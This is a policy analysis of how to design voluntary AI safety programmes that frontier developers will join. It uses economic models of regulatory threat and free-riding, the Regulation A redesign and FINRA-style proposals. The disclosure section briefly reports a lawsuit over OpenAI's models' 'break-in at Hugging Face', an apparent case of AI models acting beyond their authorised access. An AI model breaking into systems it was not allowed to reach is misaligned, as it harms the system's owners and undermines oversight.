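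Fear of disclosure probably keeps some firms out of optional pathways, but none of the cases shows that it was the main reason. Facilities that did not apply to Performance Track worried more about government scrutiny than those that did, and device makers asked for protection from lawsuits. But 24 companies accepted factory appraisals without that protection, and few drug companies used the genomic channel even after their fears had eased.

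Two explanations, lock-in and buyer demand, each depend largely on one case. The evidence for lock-in comes mainly from plantwide caps. The rise in habitat plans after the "No Surprises" promise is consistent with lock-in, but the disadvantages of going without a plan also grew in those years. The evidence for buyer demand comes mainly from engineered crops, and even there nobody has identified a buyer that refused a crop because it lacked the FDA's letter.

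Regulatory threat is the hardest explanation to judge because every cell in its column is an inference. It fits the European code, the habitat plans, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 soon after the government restricted Anthropic's models. It does not fit the crop developers, who consulted the FDA both before the agency proposed a mandate and after the proposal lapsed. Threats may have less effect on whether firms agree than on how much they agree to do, which could explain this mixed record.

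### How the threat of a law limits a voluntary deal

The best-known model of this comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator negotiates with a single polluting firm, or with a representative of its industry, over how much pollution to cut. If they do not reach a deal, the legislature may pass a law. The firm will accept a voluntary deal only if

cost of the deal ≤ chance of the law × cost of complying with the law

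Suppose a law would require an AI developer to run 100 safety tests a year at $1m each. The developer could run the same tests voluntarily for $0.8m each, because it could choose its own methods. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, its expected cost is $20m a year, so the developer will agree to run at most 25 tests to avoid the law. Without a deal, the regulator can expect 20 tests on average. Both sides therefore gain from any deal between 20 and 25 tests, and their bargaining power decides the exact number.

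| Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Most tests the company would accept | Tests the regulator can expect without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20m | 25 | 20 |
| 60% | $60m | 75 | 60 |
| 80% | $80m | 100 | 80 |

If the threat of a law is weak, the deal will be weak too, even if the company bargains in good faith. A related paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that a deal that benefits both sides always exists when there is only one firm, and that if a law is likely enough, the deal can achieve as much as would be best for society, although this is not guaranteed.

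But lobbying can change the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats that chance as the result of a lobbying contest between environmental groups and polluters. In the example, if a company cut the chance from 60% to 20%, the most it could be asked to spend on a deal would fall from $60m to $20m, so it might spend up to $40m on lobbying. The paper still finds that voluntary agreements improve on the alternative and are more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature threatens to impose.

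Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, takes a less favourable view of voluntary programmes. When political opposition rules out a tax, governments may offer publicity and modest help as a weak substitute, and the programme is then a sign that firms have little to fear.

The White House accord fits this description fairly well. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked over. With a law so unlikely, the model would predict a deal that required little of the companies, and they agreed to steps that had no penalties and at first no dates.

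Developers faced pressure from the administration as well as Congress. The administration had already shown in June that it could keep a model off the market. In October, its new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This pressure may help explain why the six companies accepted deadlines in December, although none has given it as a reason.

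### Free-riding on other firms' efforts

Threatening a whole industry with a law creates another problem, because if some firms do enough to prevent the law, the others escape it too. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut their total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't do this voluntarily, it will tax them $4 per unit. Each would then cut emissions to 8 units and earn $96 before the tax and $64 after.

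If both firms join the voluntary programme, they share the cut equally. If only one joins, it has to make the whole cut itself.

| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | A earns $64, B earns $64 |

If B joins, A earns more by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). If B stays out, A earns more by joining ($84) than by staying out ($64). In the stable result, one firm joins and the other doesn't. The industry still meets the target, but the firm that does nothing earns more. The cut also costs more than necessary, since the two firms earn $184 in total instead of the $192 they would earn by sharing the work.

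A more ambitious target can make the programme fail. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units, a firm that makes the whole cut alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax. Neither firm then gains by cutting alone, so both may stay out. In a larger industry, Dawson and Segerson expect some firms to join and the rest to free-ride.

AI developers face a similar temptation. If the White House accord delays a federal law, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without having signed it, but that may not be why they stayed out.

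But AI safety differs from the example because one developer's careful testing can't make up for another's dangerous model, whereas one factory can make up for another's emissions. A serious accident at any company could lead to a strict law for all of them, so developers that join have a reason to put pressure on those that don't. President Trump seems to be counting on this, since he said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

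A developer can also free-ride after joining, by signing a pledge and then doing as little as possible. Dawson and Segerson cite earlier models in which every firm underinvests in this way. With AI pledges, this is probably a greater risk than refusal to sign, because signing takes almost no effort, a missing signature is easy to notice, and outsiders can't easily see how much work a company has done.

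### How frontier AI differs from the older cases

Frontier developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, which makes it easier for them to organise and to notice who is missing. The day before the accord, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a report that the three companies planned their own safety body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. A small group can agree on rules faster than hundreds of factories can, but it can also write rules that suit its members.

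Frontier developers also have very large budgets. Rugaber and colleagues report that the technology companies whose executives met at the White House are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. For a company with a $100bn budget, Project XL's entry cost of about $350,000 would be $3.50 of every $1m it spends. Entry cost is the best explanation in the older cases, but it should matter little to the largest AI developers. It could still matter to a start-up.

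Time matters more to AI developers than money, because they compete to release better models first. Their models also change much faster than a factory or a reactor. A promise to run a particular test may become useless once every new model passes it, so developers have legitimate reasons to revise their commitments often. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer is updating a commitment or backing away from it.

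Disclosure may be a bigger obstacle in AI than in most of the older cases. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". People harmed in an accident might ask a court for an external auditor's report, as device makers feared would happen with factory appraisals.

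Customers alone are unlikely to provide enough pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a chatbot to competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The agencies suffer if the chatbot gives customers bad advice, so they invest in making it safer. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates with the agencies do not reflect the full value of a safer chatbot. The paper covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Underinvestment is probably worse for catastrophes, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer's customers.

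### Five predictions and how they could fail

These comparisons lead to five predictions. Some mostly describe what AI companies have already done, so they have not yet faced a real test.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pledges without penalties attract most leading US developers | Two or fewer of the five frontier developers sign the next such pledge from the US government | Mostly fits past cases |
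| 2. Participation falls as depth rises | All six accord signatories document the January steps on time and complete an external audit by the end of 2027 | Forecast, with first results in January 2027 |
| 3. Smaller, open-weight and foreign developers stay out more often | They join the next programme open to everyone at the same rate as the five | Forecast, with a mixed past record |
| 4. Companies take parts of a programme when allowed | In the next programme with separate parts, every leading developer signs all of it or none | Fits one past case |
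| 5. Commitments weaken when the threat recedes | The threat falls, and a year later developers' frameworks and testing are as strict as before | Forecast |

The first prediction is the safest and the least informative. All five frontier developers signed the White House accord. In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. But Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call in November, although it also had no penalties. The prediction therefore covers only pledges sought by the US government, whose goodwill these companies need most. Because that limit was chosen with the Paris Call in mind, only a new pledge can test it fairly.

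The White House accord is an early test of the second prediction. The three steps due by December 31, 2026, which include hiring an external auditor, are cheap for a large company, and Stan reports that the White House published the deadlines, so missing one would be embarrassing. At least five of the six signatories will probably say they have completed all three. The steps due by January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards and a board committee's review, require more change to how a company works. Fewer companies will probably publish enough to show that they have completed both, and fewer still will probably have a finished audit by the end of 2027. If two or more miss the December deadlines, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that companies reliably take cheap, visible steps.

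This test has two weaknesses. It measures whether companies follow through rather than whether they join. A company may also complete a step without saying so, as with the 2023 commitments. A better test would be a new programme that requires more, such as published audits, and is open to the same six companies. If all six joined, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

The value of the December step will also depend on who does the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. It's a good question, though her company sells AI assessments and she has an interest in the answer. A developer could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that has never tested a model, or by giving an experienced team full access to its models.

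Research on older programmes supports the third prediction. Coglianese and Nash report that firms that join environmental programmes tend to be larger, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation than those that don't. Dawson and Segerson cite a European survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations. The AI record is less clear, because several small European companies signed the EU's code. The test should count only developers that are free to join. The White House's August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so their developers' absence from it wouldn't show whether they were willing to join.

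The fourth prediction has the weakest support. xAI signed one chapter of the European code, but the other 21 current signatories signed all three. Meta could have signed only the chapters it disliked least, but it signed none. The option to join in part probably matters only to a company that strongly objects to one section and sees real value in another. A second case like xAI's would make the prediction more credible but would not show that partial signing is common.

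The fifth prediction follows most directly from Segerson and Miceli's model, but the AI record does not clearly support it. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in government testing after President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect and made the threat of regulation there real. Inaraja Vera also argues that voluntary programmes can be useful without a threat, and that they are often most useful where no other regulation is feasible. If developers kept strict frameworks after the threat had clearly faded, that would support his view.

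Congress would create a clear test if it overrode state AI laws without adding federal duties. The threat to developers could also fall if states kept their laws but enforced them laxly. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If California enforced its law laxly, outsiders could still follow how developers responded, because large developers would still have to publish and explain material changes to their frameworks. If Congress overrode the law, researchers might lose the record they needed to study the response.

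Researchers would also need a way to tell whether a revised framework is weaker or just different. They could take a model that the old version would have barred from release and check whether the new version would allow it. If so, the commitment has weakened, unless the developer has found better safeguards or new evidence that the risk is smaller.

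## Designing a voluntary AI safety programme that companies will join

Regulators can sometimes revive an optional pathway that firms have stopped using. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did so with Regulation A, which lets small companies sell shares to the public without the expensive registration that such sales normally require. Instead, the company files a shorter offering statement, which SEC staff review and clear before sales begin.

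### How Regulation A lost its users

By 2011 hardly any company completed the process. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2012) reports that companies filed 116 offerings in 1997 and 19 in 2011, and that the SEC cleared 57 in 1998 and one in 2011.

The late-1990s peak in filings also followed a redesign. In 1992 the SEC raised the limit on each offering from $1.5m to $5m and let companies test investors' interest before paying for the paperwork. Filings rose from 15 in 1992 to 116 in 1997.

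GAO asked lawyers, state officials, academics and three small companies why use had since collapsed. They described a slow and costly process. The 82 offerings that the SEC cleared from 2002 to 2011 took an average of 228 days. A company also had to register in each state where it wanted to sell, and most states judged whether the offer was fair to investors as well as whether the documents were complete. One state wanted three years of consistent earnings, which a new company could not show.

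Meanwhile the main alternative had become easier. Under Regulation D, a company can sell shares privately, mostly to wealthy people and institutions, and only has to notify the SEC. A 1996 law exempted the most common type of private sale from state registration. In 2010 and 2011 companies filed more than 15,500 Regulation D notices for sales of up to $5m, while the SEC cleared eight Regulation A offerings.

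### What the 2015 redesign achieved

Congress ordered a higher limit in 2012, and the SEC's new rules, which split Regulation A into two tiers, took effect in June 2015. *Analysis of the Regulation A Market* (Huang, 2025) counts the offerings the SEC cleared in each tier through 2024.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most a company can raise in 12 months | $20m | $50m, then $75m from 2021 |
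| State review | Yes | No |
| Audited accounts and regular reports | No | Yes |
| Offerings cleared | 273 (about 29 a year) | 1,153 (about 121 a year) |

The SEC had cleared only eight or nine offerings a year from 2012 to 2014, so use rose about 17-fold. Tier 1 kept state review, so its use, at about three times the old level, gives a rough idea of the effect of a higher limit alone. Tier 2 grew much more even though it demanded more of companies.

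The higher limit in Tier 2 cannot explain all of this difference, because half of Tier 2 offerings sought $10m or less and would have fitted into Tier 1. The companies behind them accepted audits and regular reports, probably to avoid state review, though Huang cautions that the data do not show why they preferred Tier 2. The gap between the tiers is also smaller than it looks, because a few sponsors set up many related companies (292 in one group), mostly in Tier 2.

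The revival of Regulation A was limited. According to the SEC's *Market Statistics of Exempt Offerings under Regulations A, D, and Crowdfunding* (2025), Regulation A offerings peaked at 307 in 2022 and fell to 102 in 2024. They had grown by 63% in 2021, when the SEC raised the Tier 2 limit, but Regulation D offerings grew by 66% that year, so a general fundraising boom may explain most of the increase.

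The SEC's *Staff Report* shows that companies raised $1.2bn under Regulation A in fiscal year 2025 and $378bn through the main kind of private sale. *Regulation A* (2025), a post on a website for securities lawyers, calls the redesigned route "a dud". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Aren’t Reg A Offerings More Popular Among Small Businesses?* (2023) attributes the low use to a perception that offerings are expensive. A better explanation may be that private sales remained easier for any company that could find wealthy investors.

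Companies will therefore accept more scrutiny in return for something they value, but a redesign has limited effect while the default route remains attractive. Both points apply to AI. Each of the six design choices below removes an obstacle to joining but gives up some safety.

### A benefit fixed in advance

A company values a reward less if it may never receive it. The authority running a programme can remove this doubt by stating exactly what members will get and when. But it may then have to reward a company it has come to distrust.

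A programme could offer developers that pass an independent audit a safe harbour from damages or penalties. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend narrower protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm.

Extending the protection to developers would attract more of them but could make them less careful. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1bn in damages, and it can halve that chance by spending $8m a year on safety. The safety work saves it $10m a year in damages on average, so the developer has a financial reason to do it. If a safe harbour caps its damages at $500m, the same work saves only $5m a year, and the developer has a financial reason to stop. The audit would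 therefore have to check that the developer still does the work.

Current audits may not be good enough to support a safe harbour, which could protect a developer that had misled its auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

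Access to government contracts is another possible reward. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, especially in health and defence. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests making federal purchases depend on standards written by an industry body and approved by CAISI, the government's testing centre. This benefit is uncertain because a developer that meets the conditions may bid for a contract and still lose it.

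Purchasing conditions also weaken when the government needs a particular product. If the only developer that can supply a model the military wants refuses an audit, the military must waive the condition or do without the model. Each waiver makes the audit less valuable to developers that complied. The conditions may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Standard terms in place of negotiation

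Project XL showed how expensive it is to negotiate each agreement separately. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give outside assessors private access to their models usually do so under one-off contracts, and can influence what the assessors examine and publish. Standard terms would make joining cheaper, which matters most to small developers, and would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

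Terms written for every developer may miss a danger specific to one. For example, a standard set of tests for chatbots might reveal little about a model that controls laboratory equipment. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an audit when new problems emerge. This would make audits more useful, but companies could no longer be sure what an audit would cost.

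### Limits on the use of disclosed information

Disclosure is less risky for companies when there are limits on how regulators can use the information. But those limits may also prevent a regulator from acting on a danger it learns about, as with the FDA's protected channel for genetic data. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary of each audit, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators see the full report. A few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

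A government agency cannot promise complete protection, however. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models, and expects questions about CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). The firm advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

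Congress could offer firmer protection by law, for instance by barring regulators from fining a developer for a problem it reports promptly, while still letting them stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies would then have less to fear from reporting problems. Some developers would still stay away, because a delayed release can cost far more than a fine.

### Dated terms with stated grounds for revision

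A company worries less about lock-in if it knows how long the terms will last and what could change them. A complete guarantee, like the "No Surprises" promise to landowners, would be risky in AI because a list of tests fixed for three years would outlast several generations of models.

The White House accord has dates for its first steps, as Stan reports, but its language on future changes is vague. Rugaber and colleagues quote the line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A company cannot tell from this when a law might come or what would trigger it.

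A programme can make its terms more precise without freezing them for a long time. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. A major new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Thomas would let the government change an industry body's rules only on listed subjects and with stated reasons, and companies could challenge the government's decisions in court. Developers would then know the limits on future changes, but not what the changes would be.

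### Help for the first users

Helping companies that join early gives them less reason to wait. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the leading developers try out the most demanding kinds of audit with auditors, researchers and governments. Thomas suggests rewarding early members with influence instead of money, since they would help set norms that would probably survive in a later law.

Influence over the rules attracts companies but can weaken safety, because the first members may favour tests that their own models pass easily. A cash award like the one for the first successful applicant under the Part 53 reactor rules avoids this problem, since the winner gets no say over the rules. But a few million dollars would matter little to the largest AI developers, so an award would mainly help smaller ones.

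### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

A government can also pay for safety work directly, or it can audit developers and fine those that neglect it. If a safety measure costs $10m a year and brings the developer $6m in benefits, such as fewer failures, a subsidy of a little over $4m would make it worthwhile. If an audit has a 20% chance of catching a developer that skips the measure, the fine would have to exceed $20m to have the same effect. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1m per violation, which would be too low for a single violation even if detection were certain.

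The subsidy wastes money on developers that would have acted anyway. If three of five developers already use the measure, paying all five costs $20m and changes the behaviour of only two. The government also has to audit the developers it pays to confirm that they have done the work.

Fines are a poor fit for a voluntary programme, because a developer can avoid them by not joining. They work better in a law that applies to everyone. Tsoy found in an economic model that a compulsory minimum safety level increases investment in safety, but strict rules reduce profits and could slow AI adoption or drive a developer out of the market.

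### A binding default and the FINRA model

Companies have less reason to decline a voluntary programme if a binding rule applies to those that don't join. Companies that stay out of the European code of practice, for example, must still comply with the AI Act. The risk to safety is that lawmakers may have to write the binding rule before anyone knows which tests work, and a bad rule can direct effort to the wrong tests.

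The most prominent American proposal is an industry body modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers must belong to FINRA and pay for it, and the SEC supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would vet models before release and slow the industry if needed. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted a board of independent technical experts and industry funding.

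Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a version that the SEC would oversee. Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. However, Thomas points out that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, electricity reliability and horse racing. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. The administration drafted an executive order to create an AI body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order has stalled.

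Thomas's plan is the most detailed. It would cover any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main features would work as follows:

- Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three.
- The supervisor could ask the body for a rule by a set date, and write its own if the response was inadequate.
- Companies that supply computing power would pay for the body and pass the cost on to customers, so no single developer could threaten its budget.
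- Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

Membership would be compulsory, which would require an act of Congress. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version and protect its members from antitrust claims. As with any binding default, the threat that the supervisor will write the rules itself gives developers a reason to write good ones first.

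The Cato Institute describes a lighter version in which accredited evaluators would test frontier models before and after release and audit developers' risk management. This version would not need to cover every model.

The danger is that the industry will control its own regulator. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, by Thomas's count. According to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a report from the small outlet Bureaucracy Times, FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let industry representatives hold a majority. The public majority dates from a 1996 SEC enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. If the report is right, Congress should set the balance of public and industry members on an AI body's board by law.

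There is also a constitutional problem, because courts do not allow a private body to make binding rules without government approval. The supervisor would therefore have to approve each rule. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by legal scholar Kevin Frazier on whether such a body for AI could survive a constitutional challenge. A purely voluntary body would probably avoid the problem, but it could not bind a developer that refused to join.

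### Which change would make the invented company join

The company in the first section's example declined a new approval procedure because it expected to lose $0.1m. The benefit was worth $1.0m, but the company had only a 60% chance of getting it, and the procedure would have cost $0.7m. The table shows how large a change each design choice would have to make, on its own, for the company to break even.

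| Design choice | What it changes | Present level | Break-even level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fixed in advance | Chance of receiving the benefit | 60% | 70% |
| Standard terms | Entry cost | $0.4m | $0.3m |
| Limits on the use of information | Disclosure risk | $0.1m | $0 |
| Dated terms | Lock-in | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| Help for first users | Grant for joining | $0 | $0.1m |
| Binding default | Extra cost of declining | $0 | $0.1m |

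Protecting the company's information would not by itself give it a financial reason to join, because even perfect protection would only raise the expected result from a loss of $0.1m to zero. Any of the other five changes could work if it were large enough. A guaranteed benefit would turn the loss into a gain of $0.3m, and halving the entry cost would turn it into a gain of $0.1m.

The guarantee is the best single change because it also removes the reason to wait. Suppose the 60% is an average, and the company thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 100% or 20%. With the entry cost halved, joining now is worth $0.1m. If the company instead waits a year to learn the true chance from other companies' experience, and joins only if it is 100%, it gains $0.25m on average, minus the cost of the delay, so it would probably wait. With a guarantee, it has nothing to learn by waiting and can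 join at once.

The guarantee matters even more to the largest AI developers, since they can easily afford the entry cost. A start-up might also need standard terms.

### Whether voluntary programmes prepare for a law or postpone it

Supporters of voluntary programmes think these programmes produce knowledge that lawmakers will need later. The Regulatory Review's *When Should Policymakers Consider Voluntary Regulation?* summarises Inaraja Vera's case for using them where binding rules lack political support, are hard to enforce or could fail in court. In one of his examples, state agencies often don't know which land is contaminated, and owners come forward if the state offers them money to clean it up. AI developers similarly know things about their models that regulators cannot easily find out.

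*Governing AI Without Agencies* makes a related argument for industry bodies with federal backing. Congress is slow, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules.

There is some evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. Lawmakers could see what a framework looked like before they required one. But this does not show that the law would have come later, or been worse, without those commitments.

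Opponents fear that a voluntary programme makes a law seem unnecessary. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The FDA's unfinished rule on engineered crops supports part of this concern, though the lack of a rule mattered less there because nearly every developer took part voluntarily.

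Voluntary programmes can also favour large companies, which have the staff to attend meetings and shape the terms. Smaller AI developers could not read the August testing framework, while the largest ones received a briefing at the White House. A compulsory industry body would not necessarily solve this. Thomas warns that established developers would have an interest in writing membership rules that suit them.

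Both sides have a point, and a programme's design affects which of them proves right. Lawmakers can use the test methods that a programme publishes, whereas a programme that keeps its methods secret mainly helps its members. An expiry date would also help by making Congress decide whether to renew the programme, replace it with a law or let it lapse.

The November elections may have made a stricter voluntary programme possible. WilmerHale expects a sharp increase in state and federal legislation on AI. If Segerson and Miceli's model is right, the threat of legislation should let the administration ask more of companies in 2027 than it did in September 2026. President Trump can still veto a federal bill, which limits the threat from Congress but not from the states.

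### When to make a duty compulsory

Even a successful redesign can leave most companies outside a voluntary programme. Use of Regulation A rose about 17-fold after it was redesigned, but most companies that needed money still went elsewhere. That hardly matters when the aim is to give small companies another way to raise funds, but it is a serious problem for an AI safety programme if one company that stays out can cause a disaster.

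Suppose four careful developers would each cause an average of 0.01 serious accidents a year, and a fifth would cause 0.06. Together they would cause 0.10 a year, or one every ten years. A voluntary programme halves the risk at any company that joins, but only the four careful developers join. The total falls to 0.08, so 80% participation has reduced the risk by only 20%. If the fifth developer had to join too, the total would fall to 0.05.

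The case for making a safety measure mandatory is strong when the developers that decline it are among the most dangerous, regulators know how to check compliance, and the burden is small compared with the possible harm. Reporting serious incidents meets these conditions. Regulators can define an incident and set a deadline, reporting is a small burden, and California already requires it of large developers.

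Basic outside audits probably meet it as well. They match the best current practice, and all six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors. A law could require the first of Brundage and colleagues' levels now and leave the second voluntary until there are enough qualified auditors. The two highest levels should stay voluntary for longer because nobody yet knows how to carry them out, so making them compulsory would produce paperwork instead of assurance.

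A law that requires audits also needs a body to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to the body's standards. Without such oversight, developers could meet their legal duty by hiring the least demanding auditor.

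### What a programme should publish

Few of the earlier programmes published enough for outsiders to judge them. An AI programme could avoid this by releasing the following information every year.

| Information | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| All eligible developers, marked as joined, declined or left | The uptake rate, and whether the riskiest developers stay out |
| Models each member released, models it submitted and days allowed for testing | Whether members submit their models in time |
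| How often members received the promised benefit, and how late | Whether the reward is reliable |
| Staff time and money that members spent on joining | Whether small developers can afford to join |
| Each audit's scope, assurance level, expiry date and auditor, and who paid | How far to trust the findings |
| Safety practices before joining and a year later, alongside those of non-members | Whether the programme changed anything |
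| Serious incidents at members and non-members | Whether members cause less harm, though this may take years to show |
| Every change to the terms, with the reason | Whether the programme is becoming stricter or weaker |

The designers must record developers' safety practices before the programme starts, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards. They will also need information from companies that decline to join. Those companies may refuse to provide it, so the government could require a short annual return from every frontier developer. Most of the information consists of counts, dates and names, and publishing these would not reveal how a model works or help anyone steal one.

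Public records alone will not explain companies' choices. Although the SEC has a filing for every Regulation A offering, Huang could not establish why most companies preferred the more demanding tier. An AI programme should therefore ask developers that decline to join for their reasons soon after they decide, before they settle on a public position.
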